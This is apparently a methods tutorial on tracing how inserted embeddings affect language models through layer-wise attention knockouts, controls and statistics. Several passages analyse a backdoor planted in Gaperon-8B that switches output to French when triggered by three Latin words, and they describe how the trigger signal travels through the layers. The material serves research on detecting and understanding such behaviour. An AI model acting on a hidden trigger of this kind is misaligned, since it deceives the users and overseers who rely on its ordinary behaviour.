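Real effects are seldom all-or-nothing. If each of the four reads lowered the score by five points, cutting any one layer would give 45, and both cumulative curves would rise through 45, 50 and 55 to 60. The table below includes this pattern with the others.

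| Single-layer cuts | Forward curve | Reverse curve | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery at one layer | Recovers at that layer | Recovers at that layer | One read does the harm |
| No recovery anywhere | Recovers at a later layer than the reverse curve | Recovers only on reaching an earlier layer | Separate reads can each do the harm |
| Recovery at two or more layers | Recovers at the earliest of them | Recovers at the latest of them | The harm needs all of these reads |
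| Small gains at many layers | Steady rise | Steady rise | Many reads each add a share |
| No recovery anywhere | No recovery even with all layers cut | No recovery even with all layers cut | A coding error, or a change in position numbering |

This reasoning assumes that cutting more reads never does damage itself. That assumption can fail in a real model, and the experimenter then also needs to check for damage from the cut and for backup routes.

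Tarasov and colleagues ran every schedule except windows on Llama-3.1-8B. They base their main claim on the difference between the forward and reverse curves. This difference is roughly consistent with harmful reads occurring only in the early layers.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) provide an example where the effect seems to need two reads. They studied Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers planted a backdoor during training that makes it switch from English to French when it sees three Latin words (nine tokens). They blocked access to the trigger's positions and measured how strongly the model preferred French words to English ones. Single-layer cuts had the greatest effect at layers 0 and 17. In the forward schedule, blocking layer 0 was enough to keep the model in English. In the reverse schedule,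 blocking only the last layers had no effect, and the preference for French weakened gradually as they extended the cut back to layer 17.

This resembles the pattern in which both reads are needed, but the evidence for layer 17 is weak. When Kulumba and colleagues zeroed that layer's attention output or knocked out its heads one at a time, the trigger's effect didn't fall much, and they describe the layer's contribution as unstable across prompts. They say the single-layer cut zeroed the cache entries for the trigger's positions. If they left the zeroed keys unmasked, those keys would still have received attention weight, so the single-layer results may not be comparable with those of a score cut.

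### Where information leaves is not where it does its damage

This kind of trace finds the layers at which information leaves the inserted position. Those may not be the layers at which the information changes the answer, because other positions may carry it forward first.

*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) calculates how far a relay can carry information in models whose attention covers only a limited number of recent positions. If each position can attend to positions up to 100 back at each layer, information can travel 300 positions in three layers.

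In Kulumba and colleagues' backdoor, blocking access to the trigger at layer 0 stops the switch to French, but most of the visible change in output arises 31 layers later. They also used activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run into another to see whether it carries an effect. They found that the trigger signal builds up at the last position in layers 3 to 7. It stays there through the middle of the network, where classifiers trained to recognise French in the residual stream mostly label the text as English. The MLP in the last layer then accounts for about 63% of the shift to French.

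Projected audio and video features are also inserted embeddings, and their information can reach the prediction through other positions. In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) traced these features through Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which answers questions about videos with sound. Using windows of seven layers, they found that audio and video information moves to the question's tokens in the middle layers, and from there to the last position in late layers. Blocking the last position from reading the audio and video directly had little effect. An experimenter who cut only those edges might conclude that the model does not use the video. This is one reason to block all later positions from reading an inserted vector, not only the position that makes the prediction.

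They also blocked all text tokens from attending to audio and video tokens in layer 31 and all later layers. Accuracy was 42.52%, compared with 42.24% without the cut. By layer 31 the text tokens already held the relevant information, so the lack of an effect shows only that direct attention to audio and video was no longer needed. The model may still have been using that information in later layers.

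A relay may also matter only for some inputs. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer to find the path from the root of a small tree to a given node. For long paths, the model computes parts of the route at positions that have no useful content of their own, such as commas, and later combines them at the last position. When they replaced the streams at these positions after layer 4 with streams from a different tree, the predictions didn't change for paths of up to four steps and changed very little for five. The replacement had a large effect on longer paths, so a test set with only short paths would not have revealed this relay.

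### Choosing what to measure

The outcome measure affects which cuts appear to matter. Geva and colleagues used the relative change in probability, which is sensitive and easy to read, but a probability close to zero or one can hide large changes in the logits. With two possible answers, lowering the difference between their logits from 10 to 6 changes the probability of the preferred answer only from 0.99995 to 0.9975, while an equal drop from 4 to 0 changes it from 0.98 to 0.5.

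The logit difference avoids this problem. Brinkmann and colleagues define it as

$$LD(r, r') = \text{Logit}(r) - \text{Logit}(r')$$

where $r$ is the correct token and $r'$ is a chosen competitor. Kulumba and colleagues instead take the mean logit of a set of French tokens minus the mean logit of a set of English ones. The measure works well when there is an obvious competitor, but it leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise, the logit difference moved away from French as expected. They then looked at the generated text and found repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags in 6 out of 10 cases. A model that had stopped producing language at all could look much the same on this measure as one that had gone back to English.

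Task accuracy is closest to what people care about when they say a vector harms a model, but it is coarse, because a cut can change the logits a lot without changing any answer. Each cut should therefore use the same questions as the uncut run, with results compared question by question. If a cut changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.7 points. With separate samples of 1,000 questions and accuracies near 50%, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, which is too large to detect a small effect at one layer.

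Selecting questions by how the model answered them can also create a false recovery. Suharitdamrong and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly, which makes sense for finding which cuts break a correct answer. For a harmful vector, the corresponding choice would be to keep only questions that the model answers correctly without the vector and wrongly with it. Accuracy with the vector and no cuts is then zero, so any disturbance can only raise it, and random guessing on four-choice questions would seem to recover a quarter of the loss. Testing on all the questions avoids this.

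For a compression embedding, another natural measure is reconstruction accuracy, the share of the passage's tokens that the model predicts correctly. Under teacher forcing, it doesn't fall to zero when every read is cut, because the model can guess many tokens from the preceding text and still predicts the first token from the inserted position itself. The right baseline for a drop is therefore the model's accuracy on the same passage without the embedding.

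Measuring two outcomes under the same cut helps separate explanations that one outcome would leave open. Tarasov and colleagues measured reconstruction together with accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model has to pick the most likely ending for a short passage. The possible combinations suggest different explanations:

| Task accuracy after the cut | Reconstruction after the cut | Likely explanation |
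|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | The reads are needed for both the harm and the reconstruction |
| Rises | Unchanged | The reads do harm, but reconstruction doesn't need them |
| Unchanged | Falls | The reads support reconstruction and do no measurable harm |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Neither outcome needs these reads, or other reads can replace them |
| Falls | Falls | The cut may be damaging the model |

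Khan and colleagues also measured two outcomes when they blocked the name in layers 14 to 17. The model followed a misplaced name much less often, while its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%. Without the accuracy figure, the drop could have meant that the model was answering at random. They also recorded the score of the option with the correct name minus that of the option with the correct description. The median difference fell from 12.2 to −22.4 logits, and the whole distribution shifted, so the lower rate of following misplaced names didn't come from a few borderline questions.

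### The recovery fraction

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across models because the vector may do more harm in one than in another. The recovery fraction expresses the effect of a cut as a share of the gap:

$$R = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{cut}} - \text{acc}_{\text{disturbed}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{base}} - \text{acc}_{\text{disturbed}}}$$

If the baseline accuracy is 60 and the disturbed accuracy is 40, a cut that raises accuracy to 55 has a recovery fraction of $15/20$, or 0.75. The fraction is 0 if the cut has no effect and 1 if it restores the baseline. The same formula works for logit differences and other measures, and Kulumba and colleagues use it for activation patching.

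The fraction can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A cut that lowers accuracy to 36 gives a fraction of −0.2, and one that raises it to 64 gives 1.2. A value above 1 may be noise, or the remaining reads may help the model on this particular test, so it should not be treated as an especially complete recovery.

The fraction is unstable when the baseline and disturbed values are close. If the baseline accuracy is 51 and the disturbed accuracy is 49, an error of one point in the accuracy after the cut changes the fraction by 0.5. Kulumba and colleagues had this problem with a control in which they scrambled the trigger's tokens. The two reference values were about 0.25 logits apart in the control, compared with about 6.5 for the real trigger, so a shift of 0.25 would have counted as 100% in the control and about 4% with the real trigger. They plotted the control in absolute units instead.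 Reporting the raw values alongside the fraction is sensible in any case.

Cutting every layer should make the fraction $R$ equal 1 whatever the vector does, apart from any effect of position numbering. Kulumba and colleagues note that French doesn't return even when they block the trigger's positions in all 32 layers, which they consider consistent with their finding that the signal runs through a single position. But blocking every layer would stop the trigger's other tokens from influencing the last position in any transformer of this kind, so the result hardly supports one circuit over another.

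The important feature of a cumulative curve is how early it approaches 1. If all 32 layers contributed equally, cutting five of them would give a recovery fraction of about 0.16. A forward curve that reaches 0.9 after five layers is therefore strong evidence that the harm depends on early reads. The reverse curve shows whether those reads are enough to cause the harm.

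## Controls that make a trace meaningful

Suppose an inserted vector lowers a model's accuracy from 60% to 40%, and blocking attention to it in the first five layers brings accuracy back to 55%. The simplest explanation is that the text tokens pick up something harmful from the vector in those layers. It is also possible that the knockout code changed the arithmetic, that any other vector at that position would have done the same harm, or that blocking that many attention edges shifts the score regardless of which edges they are. A matched control tests one of these explanations by changing a single feature of the run and keeping the rest the same. It makes sense to run the quickest controls first, because a mistake in the code or the baseline would invalidate every later comparison.

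### An empty mask

An experimenter can start by running the knockout code with the vector in place and no edges blocked, using the same kernel as in the knockout runs. If the output differs from the ordinary model's, part of every measured effect comes from the code. Khan and colleagues replaced Laya's attention function with their own and compared the two versions on 48 questions. The logits differed by at most 0.00006, and both versions chose the same answer to every question. Copying a layer's activations back into the same run changed nothing.

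Forty-eight matching answers don't rule out a rare fault. If the two versions disagreed on 6% of questions, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 48 answers matched. A check of this size is enough for a 50-point effect like theirs, but someone looking for a one-point effect at a single layer should run the empty mask on the whole test set.

An empty mask also can't show whether an active mask removes the right thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a fault of this kind in existing code for switching off single heads in GPT-2 small. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention sublayer's output, but the output matrix has already mixed the heads there, so the slice contains contributions from every head. The code should instead zero the slice at the input to that matrix, where the heads are still separate.

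Huang measured the importance of all 144 heads with both the faulty and the corrected code on a copying task, in which the model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.057 and shared none of their top five heads. The faulty ranking showed no obvious sign of the error, so Huang's code includes tests to check that the corrected version zeroes exactly the requested slice and leaves every other channel unchanged.

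A score cut avoids this mistake because it acts inside each head, before the model combines the heads' outputs. The equivalent test is to check that the attention weights are zero on the chosen edges, are unchanged in the layers before the cut, and sum to one for every reading position.

### The same positions without the vector

If the text starts at position 1 when the vector is present and at position 0 when it is absent, the two runs also differ in the text's positions. This matters in models such as GPT-2, which learn a separate vector for each position. The experimenter can avoid the problem by numbering the text from 1 in both runs and leaving position 0 empty in the baseline. The baseline should then match a run in which the vector is present and the cut covers every layer. If the model normally sees a beginning-of-text token, both runs should keep it in the same place, or the comparison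 will include the effect of losing that token.

When an insertion takes up many positions, the number of positions matters too. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied how irrelevant images disturb three open vision-language models answering questions about another image, using 9,052 questions from five test sets. Adding five irrelevant images lowered accuracy by 13.3 points on average. Replacing each one with a solid black image of the same size, which kept the number and positions of the inserted embeddings, reduced the drop to 3.2 points. By this measure, the images' content accounts for $(13.3-3.2)/13.3$, or 76%, of the drop.

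This share varied widely between tests. For Qwen2.5-VL, it was 91% on questions about the sizes of objects and 24% on a counting test. For LLaVA-OneVision, it reached 119% on the size questions because the black images slightly raised accuracy. The share is erratic when the total loss is small, so averaging shares across tests can mislead. The mean of Qwen2.5-VL's five shares is 72%, but computing the share from its average losses, 13.1 points with real images and 2.4 with black ones, gives 82%.

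### A random vector of equal norm

The experimenter replaces the inserted embedding with a randomly directed vector of the same norm. This control tests whether the harm depends on that particular embedding or whether any unfamiliar vector at that position would cause it.

In models such as Llama, the vector's norm has little effect at the first layer. Normalisation rescales each position's stream before the heads compute keys and values, so doubling the vector leaves its first key and value practically unchanged. The norm matters more in later layers because each layer adds an update to the stream, and a vector with a large norm keeps its direction through more of these updates than a small one. A random vector with the wrong norm might therefore match the inserted embedding at layer 0 but behave quite differently at layer 10.

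Word embeddings aren't spread evenly in all directions, so a purely random direction may itself be unusual. A stricter control draws the vector from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the embedding table. Either control is better with many draws, because a single random vector may be unusually harmful or harmless. Tarasov and colleagues include a random embedding in their tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

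The control is necessary because even tokens with no useful content change how the model processes text. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, put a long string of slashes between the system prompt and a maths question. In the first layer, each slash received little attention, but together the slashes lowered the attention on the original prompt, mostly by reducing its peaks. Shi and colleagues split the new attention output much as He and colleagues did, into a scaled-down copy of the old output and an added term. Here the added term hardly varies, because all the slashes have nearly the same value vector.

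The slashes also raised six models' scores, by 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH-500 and 0.2 to 5.2 points on AIME 2024, averaged over five runs. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer per run is worth 3.3 points, and these gains are weak evidence that filler helps reasoning. The change in attention is much more certain because it follows from the softmax. An early change in attention is therefore not evidence that the model uses what an inserted vector encodes, and undoing that change could raise or lower a score.

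### An embedding optimised for another text

A random vector differs from a compression embedding in many ways, including that it was not optimised. An embedding optimised for a different passage with the same procedure is a much closer match.

The expected result of this control depends on the claim. If the claim is that a vector encodes its passage, an embedding for another text should give the model little or no help in reproducing that passage. If the claim is that the vector harms other tasks, the other embedding may do just as much harm. The cause would then be something compression embeddings have in common, not the passage itself.

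In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) ran a similar control with activation patching. They studied how a model reassembles a word that they split into pieces, although the tokenizer could have kept it whole. Llama 2-7B handles "poor" well when it is split into "po" and "or", but handles "error" badly when it is split into "err" and "or". Busigin and Pinter copied the second layer's attention output at the second piece from the successful run into the failed run. They then measured how often the model predicted the same next token as it does after the intact word from the successful run.

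Without the patch, this happened in 3.5% of cases, and with it in 27.6%. The successful splits reached 60.4%, so the patch closed 42% of the gap. A patch from an unrelated word closed only 1%, so the copied activation carried something specific to the word. When Busigin and Pinter measured the similarity of internal representations instead, the right word's patch closed 53% of the gap and the unrelated word's closed 8%. Without the control, a researcher would not know that a patch with the wrong content can close part of the gap on that measure.

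They also tested whether this early transfer is specific to split words by applying the same patch to 1,000 ordinary two-word sequences, in pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". The patch closed 6.2% of the gap, against 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Part of this eightfold difference may come from how they chose the examples. They selected pairs of split words with a large difference in outcome but describe no such selection for the ordinary sequences. For an inserted embedding, the corresponding control is to put an ordinary word's embedding at the same position and make the same cut.

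### Other edges in the same layers

Blocking hundreds of attention edges might disturb a model regardless of which positions they connect, so another control blocks the same number of edges to other positions in the same layers. With the inserted vector at position 0 and 100 text tokens after it, blocking attention to the vector removes 100 edges per head in each layer. Blocking all later tokens from attending to token 40 removes 60 edges, and doing the same for token 60 removes 40, for a total of 100. One pair of tokens may be unusually important or unimportant for the question, so the experimenter should repeat the control with many pairs.

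Khan and colleagues blocked several kinds of edge in the same four-layer windows. They mention ten kinds, but their table of definitions lists eight. They measured how often the fine-tuned model followed a misplaced option name, which it did in 66.9% of cases with no edges blocked.

| Edges blocked | Largest change in any window (points) |
|---|---|
| Marker to its own option's name | −51.9 |
| Marker to the text under question | −1.6 |
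| Marker to the question | −2.8 |
| Marker to other options | +5.9 |
| Name to its description | +5.0 |
| Description to its name | +2.5 |
| Option tokens to other options | +5.6 |

These cuts remove different numbers of edges, but for the question and the text, that difference strengthens the result. Blocking the question had almost no effect, even though question tokens made up 14.9% of the input and the tokens of an option's own name and description together made up only 2.5%. The question also drew an average of 27.4% of the markers' attention in the middle layers, while an option's own name drew only 12.3% in the layers where it drew the most.

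Blocking the remaining kind of edge, from a marker to its own option's description, had a large effect in the opposite direction. In layers 14 to 17, it raised the rate from 66.9% to 86.2%, so the name and the description seem to have competing effects on the markers. This also explains why blocking the names hardly affected accuracy on ordinary questions, where the two agree and either is enough. When all the descriptions were deleted from the full set of 951 questions, blocking the names lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 61.5%. A cut that looks harmless on one test can therefore do serious damage on another that needs the blocked information.

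Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, used a control with more closely matched edges. Their prompts ask, for example, whether a festival should choose a Chinese person or a Caucasian American to speak on Feng Shui, or whether either would do. They measured how much the related identity's presence moves a model away from answering "either". In each of eight models, they identified two or three heads that seemed to link the identity to the cultural item. Blocking the related identity's attention to the item in those heads weakened the shift by 9.0% to 23.5%. Blocking the unrelated identity's attention to the item in the same heads strengthened the shift by 5% to 6% in the four instruction-tuned models, and did not significantly weaken it in any model.

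They also cut the related identity's edges in randomly chosen heads from the same layers, 100 times for each instruction-tuned model. The average change stayed within 0.2% of zero, and none of the 400 random sets had as large an effect as the selected heads. However, they had selected those heads by their attention on these edges, and a random head may put so little weight on them that cutting them changes almost nothing. A stricter control would also match the random heads to the selected ones by their attention weight on these edges.

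### A cut to an ordinary sink

Matching attention weights is hard for an inserted vector at position 0, because in some layers it may draw more attention than any text token. If the model uses that position as an attention sink, blocking it could have an effect unrelated to the vector. To measure this effect, the experimenter can run the model without the vector, with the usual beginning-of-text token first, and block attention from the text to that token in the same layers. This run has no harm to undo, so any change in accuracy comes from the blocking. If accuracy falls by five points, the main experiment probably understates the harm that blocking removed. If accuracy hardly changes, losing a sink is unlikely to explain the main result.

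Huynh and colleagues provide some evidence that this could matter, from two attention cuts in layers 9 to 17 of Qwen2.5-VL. When they stopped all other positions from attending to the irrelevant images, the model got wrong 5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they stopped every image from attending to anything before it, the model got 57% of them wrong. The earlier material includes the first token, which they label as the attention sink, but also the rest of the system prompt and any earlier images, so the experiment doesn't isolate the sink.

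### Subtracting the effect on a random vector

The most useful single number combines several of these controls. It is the effect of the cut on the inserted embedding $e$ minus the effect of the same cut on a random vector $r$:

$$D = (\text{acc}_e^{\text{cut}} - \text{acc}_e) - (\text{acc}_r^{\text{cut}} - \text{acc}_r)$$

Both runs use the same kernel, position numbers and number of blocked edges, so any effects of these cancel when the runs are compared, provided the effects are additive. The effect of losing an attention sink also cancels if the two vectors draw similar amounts of attention, which the experimenter can check.

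The numbers in this table are invented. The baseline accuracy is 60 in every row, and the cut covers the first five layers.

| Invented case | Embedding: uncut, cut | Random vector: uncut, cut | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the harm is specific to the embedding | 40, 55 (+15) | 52, 56 (+4) | 11 |
| Any vector does the same harm | 40, 55 (+15) | 41, 56 (+15) | 0 |
| The cut itself does damage | 40, 45 (+5) | 58, 50 (−8) | 13 |

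The embedding gives exactly the same results in the top two rows, which differ only in the results for the random vector. In the bottom row, the gain is only five points, but it might have been about 13 if the cut itself did no damage. The same cut lowers the result by eight points with a vector that did little harm to begin with.

Rearranging the formula gives another way to read it:

$$D = (\text{acc}_r - \text{acc}_e) - (\text{acc}_r^{\text{cut}} - \text{acc}_e^{\text{cut}})$$

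The first bracket is the extra harm the embedding does compared with the random vector, and the second is the extra harm that remains after the cut. In the top row, the extra harm falls from 12 points to 1, so the early layers account for 11 of the 12 points. If the cut covers every layer, the second bracket is zero and $D$ equals all of the extra harm.

The subtraction assumes that a cut does the same amount of damage in both runs, which may not hold near the ends of the scale. If the embedding has already pushed accuracy down to chance, a damaging cut can't lower it much further, but it can still lower accuracy in the random-vector run. Logit differences are a safer measure in that case. If the random vector does no harm, the cut has nothing to repair, and the random-vector run only shows whether the cut does damage.

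With several random vectors, the experimenter can also test how unusual the embedding's effect is. If it exceeds the effects of all $B$ random vectors, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for $B = 20$ and 0.01 for $B = 99$. Replacing $r$ with an embedding optimised for another text separates the effect of one passage from the effect of compression in general.

Huynh and colleagues measured the harm done by both real and black images, but they cut the attention edges only to the real ones. Making the same cuts to the black images would complete the comparison.

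### Floors, selection and chance

Huang also shows how accuracy can hide an effect. GPT-2 small answered none of the 200 arithmetic questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it was right 99.5% of the time, and the probability of the right word could fall considerably before another word became more likely. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

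Selection is a more common problem in layer traces. If no single-layer cut had any real effect and chance errors had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the best of 32 layers would still show a gain of about 1.4 points on average. Choosing the layers on some of the questions and measuring their effect on the others avoids this problem.

Huang did this for heads, using 100 copying examples to choose the five most important and another 100 to test them. On the test examples, switching off one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which means its probability fell by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 0.051 for 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen ones. No set in either group had as large an average drop as the chosen heads.

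Huang then subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying, to see whether the chosen heads were specific to copying. The difference was 0.139 for the chosen heads and 0.011 for random ones, with a p-value of 0.078. In a larger run with 500 examples it shrank to 0.056, with a p-value of 0.274. The heads clearly matter for copying, but they may matter for almost everything the model does, and a result can pass every other test without ruling that out.

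Khan and colleagues chose their layers using two sets of options and tested them on two others. In that test, the cut in layers 14 to 17 lowered the rate of following a misplaced name from 75.0% to 19.4%. They wrote down twelve predictions in advance, and nine failed, including the prediction that the model reads names in layers 0 to 7. Their expectations are therefore very unlikely to have produced the result. Floro and Benedetto acknowledge that they selected and tested their heads on the same distinction, which makes their test less independent.

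Their statistics are otherwise careful. They averaged the results for each cultural item before testing, because the 847 pairs of prompts use only 66 items. They also used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to correct for testing eight models. This procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than $0.05\,i/m$, where $i$ is its rank, and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. In a trace over 32 layers, a single effect among 31 null results would need a p-value of about 0.0016 or less.

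An average can also hide how many answers a cut damages. Huynh and colleagues counted the questions each cut fixed separately from those it broke. Of their 9,052 questions, Qwen2.5-VL answered 2,323 correctly with one image but wrongly with five irrelevant images added, and 4,118 correctly both times. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose it under every rotation of the options, which makes lucky guesses rare when there are four options.

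| Cut in layers 9 to 17 | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Later text can't read the irrelevant images | 47% | 5% |
| Images can't read anything before them | 10% | 57% |
| Answer position can't read the irrelevant images | 3% | 2% |

The cut to the text fixed the answers to about 1,090 questions and broke about 210, while the cut between images fixed about 230 and broke about 2,350. When the cut to the text was moved to layers 0 to 8, it fixed 19%, and in layers 18 to 27 it fixed 7%.

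They also gave bootstrap intervals, based on 10,000 resamples of the questions. The 95% interval for the 47% figure is 45% to 49%. This accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but not for differences between models or tests. More than half of the 2,323 questions came from the test about object sizes, where the cut between images fixed 4%. The same cut fixed 53% on BLINK, a test of basic visual perception, so the pooled figure of 10% doesn't represent either test.

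### A checklist for published traces

- Did the cut and uncut runs use the same kernel, and did an empty mask reproduce the ordinary model?
- Did the experimenters confirm that the attention weights were zero on the edges they meant to block, and only there?
- Did the baseline keep the same position numbers and the same beginning-of-text token?
- What did the same cut do to random vectors of equal norm, and to embeddings optimised for other texts?
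- What happened when they blocked as many edges, carrying as much attention, to other positions?
- Did the outcome measure have room to move in both directions?
- How many correct answers did the cut break for each wrong one it fixed?
- Did they choose the layers on different questions from the ones they report, and allow for the number of layers they tried?

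## A worked case: tracing the harm done by a compressed-text embedding

Prepending a compression embedding lets a frozen model reproduce a passage almost perfectly, but has the unwanted effect of making the model worse at choosing how the passage continues. Tarasov and colleagues measured both effects while blocking attention to the embedding at different layers, and concluded that both depend on attention to it in the early layers.

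### Cramming a passage into one vector

The technique for optimising these vectors, called cramming, comes from *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025). With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector held up to 1,568 tokens. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors held 7,168 tokens with the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

The vector doesn't have to hold all of that text, because the model can guess many tokens from the ones before them. Kuratov and colleagues therefore prefer to measure capacity as information gain,

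$$C_H = H_{\text{LM}} - H_{\text{comp}+\text{LM}}$$

where $H_{\text{LM}}$ is the model's total cross-entropy on the passage in bits, and $H_{\text{comp}+\text{LM}}$ is the same total with the vector in front. When Tarasov and colleagues crammed passages from books into Llama-3.1-8B, the gain averaged 4,391 bits for an average of 1,438 tokens, or about 3 bits per token. The optimiser also tended to need more steps for tokens to which the model alone gave a low probability.

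The original method fixes the length of the passage in advance and accepts about 99% accuracy under teacher forcing. Tarasov and colleagues found that embeddings can meet this threshold and still fail badly when the model has to generate the text unaided. In one set of runs with Llama-3.1-8B, embeddings with 99.1% accuracy under teacher forcing reproduced only 0.4% of the text in unaided generation. The remaining errors fell mostly on the first two tokens, so the model generated the rest of the text from an incorrect start.

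Each time progressive cramming adds a token, it optimises again, starting from the vector already found. Tarasov and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps for each new token and 10,000 for the whole passage. In a repeat of the Llama-3.1-8B runs, the optimiser used 9,981 steps on average, so the length it reached probably depends on the step limit as well as on how much the vector can hold. Even these embeddings don't guarantee perfect generation, because the attention kernel can change the predicted token when its lead over the next candidate is tiny.

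Many different vectors can encode the same passage. When Tarasov and colleagues started from the same vector and changed only the learning rate, the resulting vectors for Llama-3.1-8B were about 1.5 times as far from each other as from the starting point, although their information gain differed by only about 1%. A trace therefore describes the vectors that one optimisation procedure finds, and other vectors for the same text might affect the model differently.

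### What the vector does to other tasks

To measure the harm, Tarasov and colleagues optimised an embedding for the opening passage of each HellaSwag question and placed it in front of that passage, so the model still had all the text it needed. They did the same with ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Both tests offer four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | HellaSwag: without, with | ARC-Easy: without, with |
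|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.91%, 40.80% | 63.54%, 43.31% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 53.56%, 37.01% | 67.26%, 56.00% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 44.00%, 37.63% | 53.10%, 49.11% |

These results are for progressive cramming, and the original method did similar harm. The drop, which Tarasov and colleagues call moderate, looks larger when compared with chance. On HellaSwag, Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM2-1.7B each lost nearly 60% of its margin over random guessing, and Pythia-1.4B lost about a third.

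With 512 questions, each HellaSwag accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. The 21-point drop for Llama-3.1-8B is far too large to be chance. The 6.4-point drop for Pythia-1.4B is only about twice the standard error of a difference between two independent samples. Both conditions used the same questions, which should make the comparison more precise, but the harm to Pythia-1.4B is still much less certain.

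Failed reconstruction doesn't explain the drop. The accuracies with the vector include only questions whose passage the model reproduced perfectly under teacher forcing. For Llama-3.1-8B on HellaSwag, these were 500 of the 512 questions. Even if the model had answered the other 12 correctly, its accuracy would have been only 42.2%.

Part of the drop may come from how the test scores an ending. The experimenter can score the ending alone or the passage and the ending together. If the score includes the passage, option $i$ gets

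$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C + E_i}{n_C + n_i}$$

where $C$ and $E_i$ are the negative log-likelihoods of the passage and the ending, $n_C$ and $n_i$ are their lengths in tokens, and the lowest score wins. $C$ is the same for every option, but a compression embedding brings it close to zero, and this can change the winner when the endings differ in length.

Suppose the passage has 40 tokens and the embedding lowers $C$ from 120 to 4. An ending of 10 tokens with $E = 25$ scores 2.90 without the embedding and 0.58 with it. An ending of 14 tokens with $E = 30$ scores 2.78 without it and 0.63 with it. The embedding switches the choice from the longer ending to the shorter one, even though the model gives both endings the same probabilities as before.

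Tarasov and colleagues compared the two scoring methods on SmolLM2-1.7B. HellaSwag accuracy fell by 15.9 points when the score included the passage and by 12.6 points when it covered only the ending, so the scoring method does not account for most of the harm. Their main results seem to include the passage in the score, although they describe the score as normalised per suffix token. The ARC-Easy accuracies for SmolLM2-1.7B in the table above are close to the 68.72% and 55.87% they report elsewhere with the context included. With only the ending scored, they report 53.88% and 41.63%.

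### The collapse on MMLU and the random vector

Tarasov and colleagues also tested free generation on 512 MMLU questions, with five solved examples before each question. They compressed either the examples alone or the whole prompt, including the question. As a control, they used a random vector in place of the optimised one.

| Model | No vector | Random vector | Examples compressed | Whole prompt compressed |
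|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.22% | 62.71% | 48.14% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.13% | 59.18% | 56.07% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 50.98% | 46.66% | 45.91% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 28.15% | 27.01% | 21.27% | 4.83% |

When the vector encoded the whole prompt, three of the four models produced no valid answers. The random vector did little harm by comparison, so having an unfamiliar vector at the front of the input doesn't by itself explain the failure.

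It is less clear why accuracy falls all the way to zero. The caption to these results places ordinary tokens after the vector, but the discussion contrasts the whole-prompt condition with the one in which uncompressed tokens follow it, which suggests that nothing follows the vector when the whole prompt is compressed. If so, a score of zero would be unsurprising. The vector is optimised to make the model output the first token of the prompt, so the model would start reciting the prompt instead of answering the question. The random vector would also not be a matched control, because its runs must have included the question for Llama-3.1-8B to reach 62.71%.

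The results with only the examples compressed are easier to interpret, because the question is in the input either way. Accuracy with the optimised embedding was 14.6 points lower than with the random vector for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.8 points lower for SmolLM2-1.7B, which is well within sampling error. This test therefore provides good evidence of harm specific to the optimised embedding for Llama-3.1-8B, but hardly any for SmolLM2-1.7B. Even for Llama-3.1-8B, some of the loss could come from missing examples if the vector replaced them.

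### Blocking the reads

The main knockout experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and 512 HellaSwag questions, with 1,000 optimisation steps for each embedding. Tarasov and colleagues measured HellaSwag accuracy and teacher-forced reconstruction under single-layer, forward cumulative and reverse cumulative cuts.

Blocking attention to the embedding in a single early layer sharply lowered reconstruction, while HellaSwag accuracy stayed at the level the embedding had reduced it to or rose slightly. Blocking attention in a single late layer hardly changed either measure.

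The forward cut restored HellaSwag accuracy to the baseline once it covered the first several layers, while reconstruction got steadily worse. With the reverse cut, accuracy stayed near its disturbed level across most of the network and recovered only when the cut reached the early layers.

Tarasov and colleagues plot these results without a table of values, and they don't state the layer at which either curve recovers. Sampling error also limits the precision of the plots. A standard error of 2 points is about a tenth of the gap between the baseline and the disturbed accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B. The forward curve's return to baseline is much larger than the standard error, but the slight gains from cutting single early layers could be noise.

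They repeated all three schedules on Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B, which have 24 layers each, and report the same pattern in both. The SmolLM2-1.7B replication is more convincing because the embedding harmed that model more. For Pythia-1.4B, one standard error is about a third of the gap, so a single point on its curve can't reliably distinguish half recovery from full recovery.

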